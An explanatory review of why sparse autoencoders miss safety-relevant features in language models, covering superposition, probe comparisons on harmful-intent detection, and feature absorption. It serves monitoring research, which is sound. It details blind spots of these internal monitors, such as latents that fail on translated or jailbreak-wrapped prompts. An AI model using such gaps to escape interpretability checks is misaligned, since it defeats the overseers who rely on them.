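# Why Sparse Autoencoders Miss Safety-Relevant Features: Absorption, Superposition and Unexplained Variance

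## Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Ideally, one part would represent French text and another a request to do harm, so an overseer could check for dangerous content inside the model as well as in its output. A linear probe, an older and simpler tool for such checks, is a classifier that a researcher fits to the same activity using labelled examples. Understanding how an SAE can miss something that a probe catches requires knowing how a language model is thought to store information, what SAE training rewards, and what the usual scores measure.

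### Activations and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. Such a list is an activation, and one can picture it as a point, or an arrow, in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which transform the vector at a single token, both read from this stream and add their output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer ℓ as

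h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h_0 is the vector for the input token itself. The stream therefore holds the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote, and most of the SAEs discussed below work on it.

The single coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and the model would compute the same thing. Inside an MLP block this is no longer true, since a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately; these coordinates are the neurons, and there is some reason for a concept to line up with one of them. For the stream, researchers look for directions instead. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a property which the model represents, a feature, corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

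a ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and xᵢ is its strength on the current token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason to expect this format: a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored feature in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several. SAEs assume that the hypothesis holds, but the evidence supports a weak version of it better than a strong one. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes as evidence for the hypothesis, but list representations that do not fit it and conclude that it is a useful approximation in some settings.

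### Superposition and polysemanticity

Superposition occurs when a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Using these nearly perpendicular directions causes interference, because a reading along one direction also picks up a little of every direction that overlaps with it.

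Whether superposition is worth the interference depends on how often the features occur. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the network loses little by letting them share dimensions. These are toy networks with synthetic inputs, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results carry over to real networks.

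A unit is polysemantic if it fires in response to several unrelated concepts. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

A small case shows how superposition can produce such a neuron. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the model needs three features, say "French", "code" and "insult". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the arrangement with the three directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −½. One way to place them is

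French = (0.87, 0.5), code = (−0.87, 0.5), insult = (0, −1).

The second neuron takes the value 0.5 on both French text and code, so its value alone cannot distinguish these two unrelated features. Rotating the arrangement does not help, because an axis in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the three directions, so each neuron must respond to at least two of the features.

Anyone who knows the three directions can still recover the features, as long as few are active at once. If only "French" is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, removes the two false readings and leaves the correct one. If "French" and "code" are both present at strength 1, their readings fall to ½ each. If all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, and the activation is the same as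 if none were present.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie on perpendicular axes, one neuron each, and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, yet the features are still perpendicular and no information is lost. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons, and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls it one hypothesised cause. Superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, though a widely held one.

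### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to learn the stock. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, did this for a transformer with one layer, and others have since trained SAEs with millions of units on commercial models. The network has two steps:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

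The encoder multiplies the activation a by a matrix W_enc, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function σ, typically a ReLU or a variant of it. The result f is a list of numbers, usually much longer than a and mostly zero. Each entry of f is a latent. The latent's row of W_enc is its encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and its column of W_dec is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction â. The two directions can differ. The word "feature" is best kept for what the model itself represents, because it is disputed whether a given latent matches a feature.

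In the original recipe, training minimises the average over many activations of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The squared error encourages accurate reconstruction, and the second term, a penalty weighted by λ, encourages sparsity. Training uses no labels, and neither term depends on whether a latent corresponds to a concept anyone cares about. Interpretable latents are a hoped-for by-product of reconstructing activations from few latents.

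There are several ways to enforce sparsity. The L1 penalty in the formula penalizes the sum of the latents' values. It replaces a count of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimize directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. One known defect of L1 is shrinkage. Because the penalty depends on the size of active latents as well as their number, training pushes their values below what an accurate reconstruction needs. TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the others to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero.

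Two numbers usually describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. One SAE that appears often in work on absorption has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so that on a typical token well under one latent in a hundred is active. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that ends up in the reconstruction error a − â:

E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²,

with ā the mean activation. For SAEs trained on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, including one with 34 million latents, Shi and colleagues report an explained share of at least 65%, which leaves up to 35% in the error. The figure is a total over all directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each, and a concept that contributes little variance could be missing from â almost without changing it.

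### Probes and their scores

A dense probe is a linear classifier trained on all coordinates of an activation a, most often by logistic regression. It learns a direction v and an offset c from labelled examples and converts v·a + c into a probability that the concept is present. A k-sparse probe is trained the same way, but on only k SAE latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) choose these latents by fitting a probe with an L1 penalty and keeping the latents with the largest weights. Setting k = 1 is one way to find a concept's main latent, the one a researcher would label with the concept's name. Another way is to take the latent whose encoder direction is closest to the dense probe's direction.

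The comparison between the two methods is unequal by design, because the probe is trained on labels for the concept and the SAE is not. A successful probe shows that the concept can be extracted linearly, but not that the model uses it. The concept may also be present even if a probe performs poorly. For example, Shi and colleagues describe two rare features stored in a single dimension with opposite signs. A pair of ReLUs reads both correctly unless they occur together, but the best linear prediction never explains more than half the variance of either.

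Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. In a made-up example, 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and a latent fires on 60 prompts, 57 of which are harmful. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 57%. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.71. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

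The latent in the example can score at most about 0.78 on this measure. It assigns zero to 43 harmful prompts and to nearly all the harmless ones, so it does no better than chance at ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one when both score zero. A single latent therefore scores lower when it fails to fire on harmful prompts, even if it is almost always right when it does fire. A dense probe doesn't have this ceiling because it gives every prompt a graded score.

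L0 affects this balance. Chanin and colleagues tested Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, on identifying a word's first letter, a task with a known answer. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. None of the SAEs matched the dense probe. The researchers warn against inferring an optimal L0 from these results, which vary from letter to letter.

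### Four ways to fail

The statement that an SAE failed to recover a feature can mean four different things.

An SAE may have no latent for the feature. Training allots latents to whatever lowers the loss, and a rare or faint concept may not lower it enough to get one. The reconstruction can still contain the concept, built from latents that represent other things. In an experiment summarised by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues built synthetic activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on them. Two common designs explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close match among the decoder directions. The result depended heavily on the design, since a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting.

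A latent may fire for a concept and little else, so that its label looks right, but fail to fire on some of the cases it should cover. Such a latent has high precision but low recall. One possible cause is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent carries the general direction on those cases.

The latent may fire for other concepts as well as the feature, which lowers its precision and makes its label misleading. This is polysemanticity, the problem that sparse autoencoders were meant to solve.

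The reconstruction may instead lose the information. In that case, the part of the activation a that a dense probe relies on is mostly in the reconstruction error a − â, and a probe trained on the reconstruction â does worse than one trained on a.

These can occur together, and a single score cannot distinguish them. Karvonen and colleagues, whose results also appear in Shi and colleagues' survey, trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from game transcripts, where the true state of the board is known at every move. When single latents were tested as classifiers of board properties, the best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes. On a second test, which reconstructs the board from all latents with a precision of at least 0.95, the best SAEs scored 0.85 and the probes again scored 0.98. Because the two tests compute different quantities, the difference only suggests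 that much of what a single latent misses is available in other latents, and it does not show what happened to the rest.

Harmful intent poses the same problem, but without a known board to check against. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting it in prompts from outside the training distribution. A missing latent, a latent with holes, a mixed latent or a loss in the reconstruction could each explain that result, which doesn't by itself show which of them accounts for most of the shortfall.

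## The gap between probes and autoencoders on harmful intent

In a long informal post published in March 2025, Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs let researchers do anything useful that simpler methods don't already do. SAEs did not show the advantage on unfamiliar prompts that the team had expected. A dense probe can use any pattern that separates its training examples, including accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. The team expected SAEs to do better because a probe restricted to a few latents, each corresponding to a recognisable concept, should have less opportunity to rely on accidental patterns.

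### The experiment

The team worked with Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of a Google model with nine billion parameters. For training, they used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The label describes what the user wants, regardless of how the model responds, so a prompt counts as harmful even if it contains a jailbreak (text added to get past the model's safety training) and the model complies.

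Alarming words alone would reveal many of these prompts as harmful, so the team also altered some of them. They attached jailbreaks to harmful requests, which makes the harm harder to recognise. They made other requests innocuous by placing the unchanged text inside another instruction, such as a question about how many words it contains.

The out-of-distribution (OOD) test used different sources from the training data, namely another set of harmful requests, internal chat data, and harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. The jailbreak templates and innocuous instructions used to alter prompts were also absent from training. Where templates differed in strength, the team used the weaker ones for training to make the test harder. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test.

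Probing worked most reliably on the residual stream at layer 20. A classifier of whole prompts must also combine the activations of many tokens. Taking each latent's maximum activation over the prompt was generally best, but using only the token that ends the user's turn worked about as well. Smith and colleagues suspect that information about harmfulness accumulates at that token.

The SAEs came from the Gemma Scope collection. Those for the chat model were trained on ordinary pretraining text formatted to look like user prompts. The team worried that these SAEs might lack latents for things that occur mainly in conversation, so they fine-tuned them on chat data. They also tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some latents before fine-tuning, and mixing the probes' prompts into the training data. None of these variants did clearly better than plain fine-tuning, although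 the team acknowledged that their setup may be too noisy to reveal small differences.

### Results

The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the OOD set. So the activations contained enough information for a linear classifier to identify harmful intent, even in unfamiliar prompts, regardless of what the SAEs missed.

Single latents did much worse. According to the post's summary, they failed to fit even the training set, but in the detailed results the best single latent from a fine-tuned SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases.

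The team then trained k-sparse probes with k between 2 and 50. With enough latents, these were nearly perfect on prompts from the training distribution. Enough means about 20 in the post's summary but 5 or more in its results section, where a small gap generally remains. The k-sparse probes did distinctly worse on the OOD set, while the dense probe hardly changed. The team got similar results whether they chose latents by the difference in mean activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by an L1 penalty. Both methods rely on the training prompts, so a different set of latents might have generalised better.

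Smith and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap to the dense probe, so a shortage of chat data explains at most part of the gap.

A further test used a linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This probe can combine all the latents, so any shortfall against a probe on the original activation comes from what the reconstruction loses, rather than from the difficulty of choosing a few latents.

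| | Training set | Held-out prompts, same distribution | OOD set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe on activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss on the reconstruction, original SAE | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss on the reconstruction, fine-tuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss is negligible within the training distribution. On the OOD set it is small in absolute terms but large relative to the dense probe's error. The dense probe ranks a random harmful prompt below a random harmless one in about one of every thousand pairs, and a loss of 0.048 raises this to about one in twenty. Some of the information the dense probe uses on unfamiliar prompts is evidently hard to read from the reconstruction, but this figure alone does not show how much of the k-sparse probes' shortfall has the same cause.

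SAEs also affected these numbers indirectly. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to fire on question marks. Alpaca contained questions, whereas the harmful examples were all instructions. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, so the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data. Without the SAEs, it might have learned the same accidental patterns and generalised less well. The comparison therefore understates how useful the latents were, although Smith and colleagues think other methods could have found the same problems.

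### Four candidate explanations

Smith and colleagues describe three kinds of pattern a probe can learn from its training set: noise specific to those examples, spurious correlations that hold throughout the training distribution but not beyond it, and the true signal. Noise cannot explain the gap, because dense and k-sparse probes were both nearly perfect on new prompts from the training distribution. The k-sparse probes must therefore have relied more on spurious correlations or captured less of the true signal. The team offers four possible reasons for this.

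- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. Even a perfect SAE, with one latent for each concept the model uses, would then need many latents to express it. The category may also be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever wrote the labels, but in that case the dense probe's success on new datasets is surprising.
- Harmful intent may be a simple function of a few concepts which the SAE has not learned cleanly.
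- The dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions altogether, so that the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
- The SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as real ones. A limit on the number of latents would then give a probe no reason to prefer the true signal.

They guess that several of these explanations apply together, but they do not estimate how much each contributes. Better training might fix unclean or missing latents, but if no small set of latents can express the concept, that would point to a limit of the method. If spurious latents are the problem, researchers could remove them by hand, though the team had in effect already done some of this by cleaning the data.

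The list does not include absorption as a separate cause. Smith and colleagues mention it only in the introduction, as one way latents become warped, and it would fit best under concepts not learned cleanly. Absorption could produce the observed pattern if a general latent for violence did not fire whenever a more specific latent, say for poisoning, did. A k-sparse probe could compensate by including the specific latents that matter in its training prompts, but it would still miss those that matter only in new prompts. However, a dictionary that never had a general latent for violence would lead to the same result, so the pattern alone does not show that absorption is the cause.

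### Probing beyond harmful intent

One experiment on one concept may not be representative. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from whether a headline appeared on the front page to whether one sentence logically entails another. Their main results also come from layer 20 of a Gemma 2 9B model, and they repeated the core experiments on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies are not fully independent, since Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both.

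The experiment simulates choosing a method before seeing the test results. For each task, the researchers trained five ordinary kinds of classifier on the activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its test score. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the candidates. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. An SAE probe that does best on validation data therefore doesn't necessarily do better on test data.

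Kantamneni and colleagues expected little from SAEs in these easy conditions, where a dense probe has all the data it needs. They then cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples between 5% and 95%, and flipped up to half of the training labels. On average, SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions. The researchers also compared eight SAE designs from different dates on a smaller Gemma model. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers acknowledge that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage, which limits what such comparisons can show about SAEs.

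Their tests under changed conditions bear most directly on harmful intent. For eight tasks, they trained probes on ordinary data and tested them on altered data, such as prompts in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression on the activations generalised better than the SAE probes. To find out why, the researchers used a language model to rank the latents by relevance and removed the ones that seemed spurious. On two of the three tasks they examined, this raised the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the drop they were trying to explain, so spurious latents were not the main problem in these cases.

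One task is to detect whether a text contains the phrase "living room". A single latent with that label reached an AUROC of 0.99 on English prompts, but only 0.64 after the prompts were translated into French. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English version and did not fire on the French one at all. Anyone who tested it only in English would have thought it an excellent detector. The translation test cannot show whether another latent carries the same concept in French, as it would under absorption, or whether the model stores the English phrase separately.

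The study also reports a fairly good result for a single latent. On a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a latent that appears to fire on ungrammatical text had an AUROC of only 0.76, but many of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels. Measured against that vote, the latent, an SAE probe with 128 latents and a dense probe had about the same overall accuracy. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent did best and the dense probe worst. This is plausible because a probe trained on wrong labels will learn some of the errors, whereas the SAE was trained without labels. The result is closer to recovery of a concept than most in this section, although an AUROC computed against noisy labels can't measure how complete the recovery is.

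The available evidence on deception is limited. Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also tried SAE probes in 2025 and found that linear probes outperformed them.

An earlier study by Anthropic was more favourable to SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on an 18-layer transformer and Claude 3 Sonnet to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They gave the SAEs extra biology text during training. On synthetic prompts, classifiers that used each latent's maximum activation over the prompt were as good as classifiers on the raw activations, or slightly better. On a dataset of prompts written by people, the classifiers on raw activations did better. The researchers asked readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

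The study's best result for SAEs came from changing the format of the prompts. When the researchers translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or converted them into a text encoding called base64, the classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one on raw activations. This seems to conflict with the "living room" example, but the classifier could use the whole dictionary, and a gap in one latent matters less when others can fill it. The 0.96 therefore does not show that any single latent, or small group of latents, recovered the concept of a bioweapons request across languages.

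Kantamneni and colleagues suggest two reasons why they could not reproduce the advantage. The Anthropic team may have used one of the few datasets that suit SAEs, or its baseline may have been too weak. That baseline took the maximum of each coordinate of the raw activations, although these coordinates have no special status. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second explanation on 60 of their tasks. Against dense probes that read only the last token, SAE probes won 2.2% of the time when they also read only the last token, and 19.6% when they used maxima over all tokens. When the dense side could also use a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. A good part of their apparent advantage therefore came from reading more tokens.

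Bricken and colleagues also found that a classifier trained only on the reconstruction error performed about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or on the full activation. They did not investigate further, but suggested that shrinkage leaves a remnant of each active latent's direction in the error. Information about a concept can therefore be present in both the latents and the error, so finding it in the error doesn't prove that the latents lack it.

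### Successes, and what they demonstrate

SAEs have done well on several safety tasks since these comparisons. Whether a success is evidence about missed concepts depends on what the task requires. To recover a concept, an SAE needs one latent, or a few, that fire when and only when the concept is present. A method that combines hundreds of latents can work without recovering the concept in this sense. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery either. In the synthetic tests of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the known features.

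Kantamneni and colleagues report that the SAE classifiers in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) beat baseline methods on safety-relevant datasets. The classifiers used every latent in the dictionary, treated each as either on or off, and combined information from several tokens, whereas the baselines read a single token. The result is evidence that the latents are useful as a group, but it raises the same doubt about the baseline as the Anthropic study.

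In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) studied how to detect unsafe content without any unsafe training examples, which an ordinary probe cannot do. They encoded about 206,000 safe examples per model with an SAE and clustered them. A new input's score is its distance from the centre of the nearest cluster, counting only the latents most often active on safe data, and a high score marks the input as suspicious. A second version also adapts the SAE to each cluster and uses the reconstruction error as the score.

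On the five larger of six models, the distance method had AUROCs between 0.856 and 0.937, and the adapted version between 0.896 and 0.919. A supervised linear probe trained with unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. The difference is more noticeable at a fixed false alarm rate. With 5% of safe inputs flagged, the distance method caught between 26% and 68% of the unsafe ones, depending on the model, while the probe caught at least 90%. A standard statistical model of the raw activations, which doesn't need an SAE, nearly matched the two SAE methods. Its AUROC averaged 0.903 on these five models, against 0.904 for the distance method and 0.909 for the adapted version.

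This anomaly detector responds to anything unusual, harmful or not. When Chen and colleagues added harmless text from unfamiliar domains, the distance method's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, so on some models it ranked harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Calibrating each cluster with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data largely solved this, and the adapted version scored above the supervised probe on all six models. This is an impressive practical result, but it provides little evidence that the autoencoder recovered a feature for harmful intent, because the method selects latents that are common in safe text and none of them has to represent harm.

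SAEs can also be used for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) compared the latents active on a harmful request with those active on the same words inside a jailbreak. They selected the latents that shifted consistently and, while the model was running, pushed them back towards their values on the plain request. On four models, this gave a better balance between safety and general ability than the equivalent method on raw activations, including against types of jailbreak absent from training. A fine-tuning method reached higher peak safety on three of the four models, but users could not adjust its trade-off between safety and ability.

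One of the four models was Gemma 2 9B IT, again at layer 20, so a difference in model or depth does not explain the contrast with the harmful-intent experiment. The tasks make different demands on the SAE. Effective steering often required tens to hundreds of latents. The method also adds the reconstruction error back after the change, which preserves whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Since the decoder only adds up directions, the whole intervention amounts to adding one fixed vector to the activation, and the SAE helps choose that vector. Assogba and colleagues show that latents are useful together for this purpose, but they did not test whether any of them detects harmful intent.

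Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) come closest to the question of recovery in *Safe-SAIL*, because they examined latents one at a time. They trained SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, using data about pornography, politics, violence and terror. To find relevant latents, they wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one concept and looked for latents that fire on only one prompt in a pair. A language model then described what each latent responds to. They publicly released 1,758 latents with safety-related labels.

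The labels fit only moderately well. To check them, the researchers had a language model predict each latent's activity from its description. They tried three models for writing the descriptions, and the best achieved an average correlation of about 0.33 between predicted and actual activity. Weng and colleagues point out that most of the evidence is correlational, though some preliminary steering experiments support it. They also found many narrow latents but no general one for harmful intent. A detector built on the collection would have to combine many of these latents and would depend on the list being complete.

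Their comparison of SAE settings suggests that reconstruction accuracy can be a misleading measure of quality. Among SAEs trained on the output of one MLP block, the number of safety-related latents rose from 366 with 20 active latents per token to 1,160 with 200, then fell to 264 with 1,000. The SAE with 2,000 active latents had the most accurate reconstruction, but the researchers found no safety-related latents in it. They think this is because safety concepts occupy a small part of the space, to which a less sparse SAE devotes fewer latents.

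Weng and colleagues also describe cases in which the relevant latents barely activated. When they gave the model a harmful prompt in Hindi, latents that had responded to an English prompt on the same subject were weak or inactive, and the model failed to refuse. The model itself may not have recognised the content, so the SAE may not be at fault. In another test, three latents responded to the addresses of pornographic websites, but only barely to one of the 20, even though the model consistently described that site as adult content. The researchers suggest that the model may associate the site only weakly with explicit material, or that unidentified latents carry the information. Absorption by a latent specific to that site would be an example of the second explanation.

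## How feature absorption arises

Some features never occur without another. The token "short" always starts with S, so if a model represents both the word and its first letter, the first-letter feature is active whenever the word feature is. Chanin and colleagues call the general feature the parent and the specific one the child. Absorption begins with such a pair. The child's latent comes to add the parent's direction to the reconstruction along with its own, and the parent's latent stops firing on inputs that contain the child.

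*Tree SAE* (2026) gives an example with names. If one latent specialises in "Lily", a general latent for female names may come to fire on every female name except Lily. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate the general latent would label it "female names" and have no reason to suspect a gap, because Lily would not be among them.

### Why silence is cheaper

Let the perpendicular unit vectors p and c be the directions of the parent and child features. An input that contains both features at strength 1 has the activation p + c, which an SAE with two latents can reconstruct in two ways.

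| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | p and c | p and (p + c)/√2 |
| Latent values, parent alone | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Latent values, parent and child | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| L1 cost, parent and child | 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| Active latents, parent and child | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both arrangements reconstruct the input perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. That term is lower with absorption, whether it counts the active latents or sums their values.

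Absorption improves sparsity only if the parent latent stays off when the child feature is present. If the parent latent also fired with a value of 1, the reconstruction would be 2p + c, which contains the parent twice. An encoder direction of p − c prevents this, since it gives 1 on p and 0 on p + c. The parent latent's decoder direction is still exactly p, so comparing it with the true feature would show a perfect match. Finding the missed activations would require examining the encoder or measuring recall.

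Absorption does not result from a shortage of latents, because both arrangements use two. Feature composition differs in this respect. *Tree SAE* illustrates it with a latent for "red triangle" that replaces separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Red things and triangles also occur apart, so a dictionary that covers every case needs the two separate latents as well as the combined one. In absorption, the child never occurs without its parent, so no input requires a latent that writes c alone.

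### A toy experiment and a proof

Chanin and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic activations built from features they chose themselves. The four features had perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, and each had a strength of 1 when active. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on 100 million of these activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly.

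In the second run, the second feature occurred only together with the first, still on 5% of inputs. The first latent's decoder direction again matched the first feature, but the latent now fired only when the second feature was absent. The second latent fired whenever the second feature was present and added both features' directions to the reconstruction. The other two features were unaffected. The first latent had perfect precision for the first feature but only 80% recall, because the second feature was present in one in five of the first feature's occurrences.

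The same paper contains a proof that absorption lowers the loss. It describes the degree of absorption by a number δ between 0 and 1. The encoder directions are p − δc for the parent latent and c for the child latent, and the decoder directions are p and c + δp. On an input with the parent alone, the latents have the values 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is p. On an input with both, the values are 1 − δ and 1, and the reconstruction is

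(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The reconstruction is thus perfect for every δ. If P₁₁ is the probability that both features are present and P₁₀ the probability that only the parent is, the average L1 cost of the two latents is

P₁₁(2 − δ) + P₁₀.

This falls steadily as δ rises, provided that the child occurs at all. Any positive penalty on the latents' values therefore favours full absorption.

The proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer as δ rises, but SAE training often fixes the length of decoder directions at 1. Otherwise, the network could reduce the L1 penalty simply by lengthening them and shrinking the latents' values. With the length fixed, the penalty for an input with both features is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, but by a total of 0.59 instead of 1. At the firing rates of the toy experiment, full absorption lowers the pair's average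 L1 penalty from 0.30 to about 0.27 per input. The reduction is small, but absorption does not make the reconstruction less accurate, so no other term in the loss offsets it.

The proof compares only arrangements of this form and does not show that training will find the one with the lowest loss, though training did find it in the toy experiment. Chanin and colleagues also found clear absorption in an SAE without an L1 penalty. This was a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps a fixed average number of latents active per input, in this case two. It had 12 features to learn, including one nested pair. The absorption is unsurprising because an average of 2.14 features were active per input, slightly more than the limit. If one latent covers the nested pair whenever both features are present, the SAE needs an average of only 1.90 active latents.

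The SAE's encoder could have represented the toy parent completely, but the training objective favoured an incomplete latent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a single ReLU latent can fire on exactly the examples of a concept if, roughly speaking, a flat boundary separates them from all other examples. The toy parent meets this condition because a reading along p is 1 when the parent is present and 0 when it is not.

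### Varying strengths and imperfect nesting

When both strengths are fixed at 1, the data cannot show whether the child's own direction is c or p + c. The SAE may therefore have correctly found a child feature that overlaps with its parent. Either way, the parent latent fails to fire on cases that its label covers, which is a problem for anyone who uses it as a detector.

If the parent and child vary in strength independently, the data are enough to tell their directions apart, and full absorption makes the reconstruction less accurate. A latent has only one value per input, so it can add the two directions only in a fixed ratio. When the parent has strength x and the child has strength y, a single latent along (p + c)/√2 leaves a squared error of at least (x − y)²/2.

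When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1, they found what they call partial absorption. With both features at strength 1, the child latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent latent a value of 0.22. The parent latent fell to 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and did not activate at 0.75. We would expect these values if the child latent points along c + 0.78p, scaled to length 1. It then supplies 0.78 of the parent on each of these inputs, and the parent latent adds any remainder. At a strength of 0.75, the child latent alone slightly overstates the parent.

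Partial absorption reduces the L1 penalty by about 0.51 per joint input, compared with 0.59 for full absorption. In a TopK SAE, however, a weakly active latent takes up a place just as a strongly active one does, so absorption frees a place only when the latent is completely inactive. JumpReLU may make a partially absorbed latent completely inactive, because a weak value can fall below the latent's threshold.

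Absorption also occurs when the nesting is imperfect. In another variant, the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time. The parent latent's value was still only 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when the parent was alone. The child latent contained about a third of the parent's direction, so it wrongly added some of the parent to the reconstruction when the child occurred alone. This error limits how far absorption can go, and it matters more when the child occurs alone more often.

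### "Short" and "starts with S"

The clearest example in a real language model comes from Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues prompted the model with a list of words and their first letters, ending with a word whose first letter was missing, and examined the activation at that last word. In a layer-3 Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though a dense probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it.

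Another latent, number 1085, fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). That is about a fifth of the main latent's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

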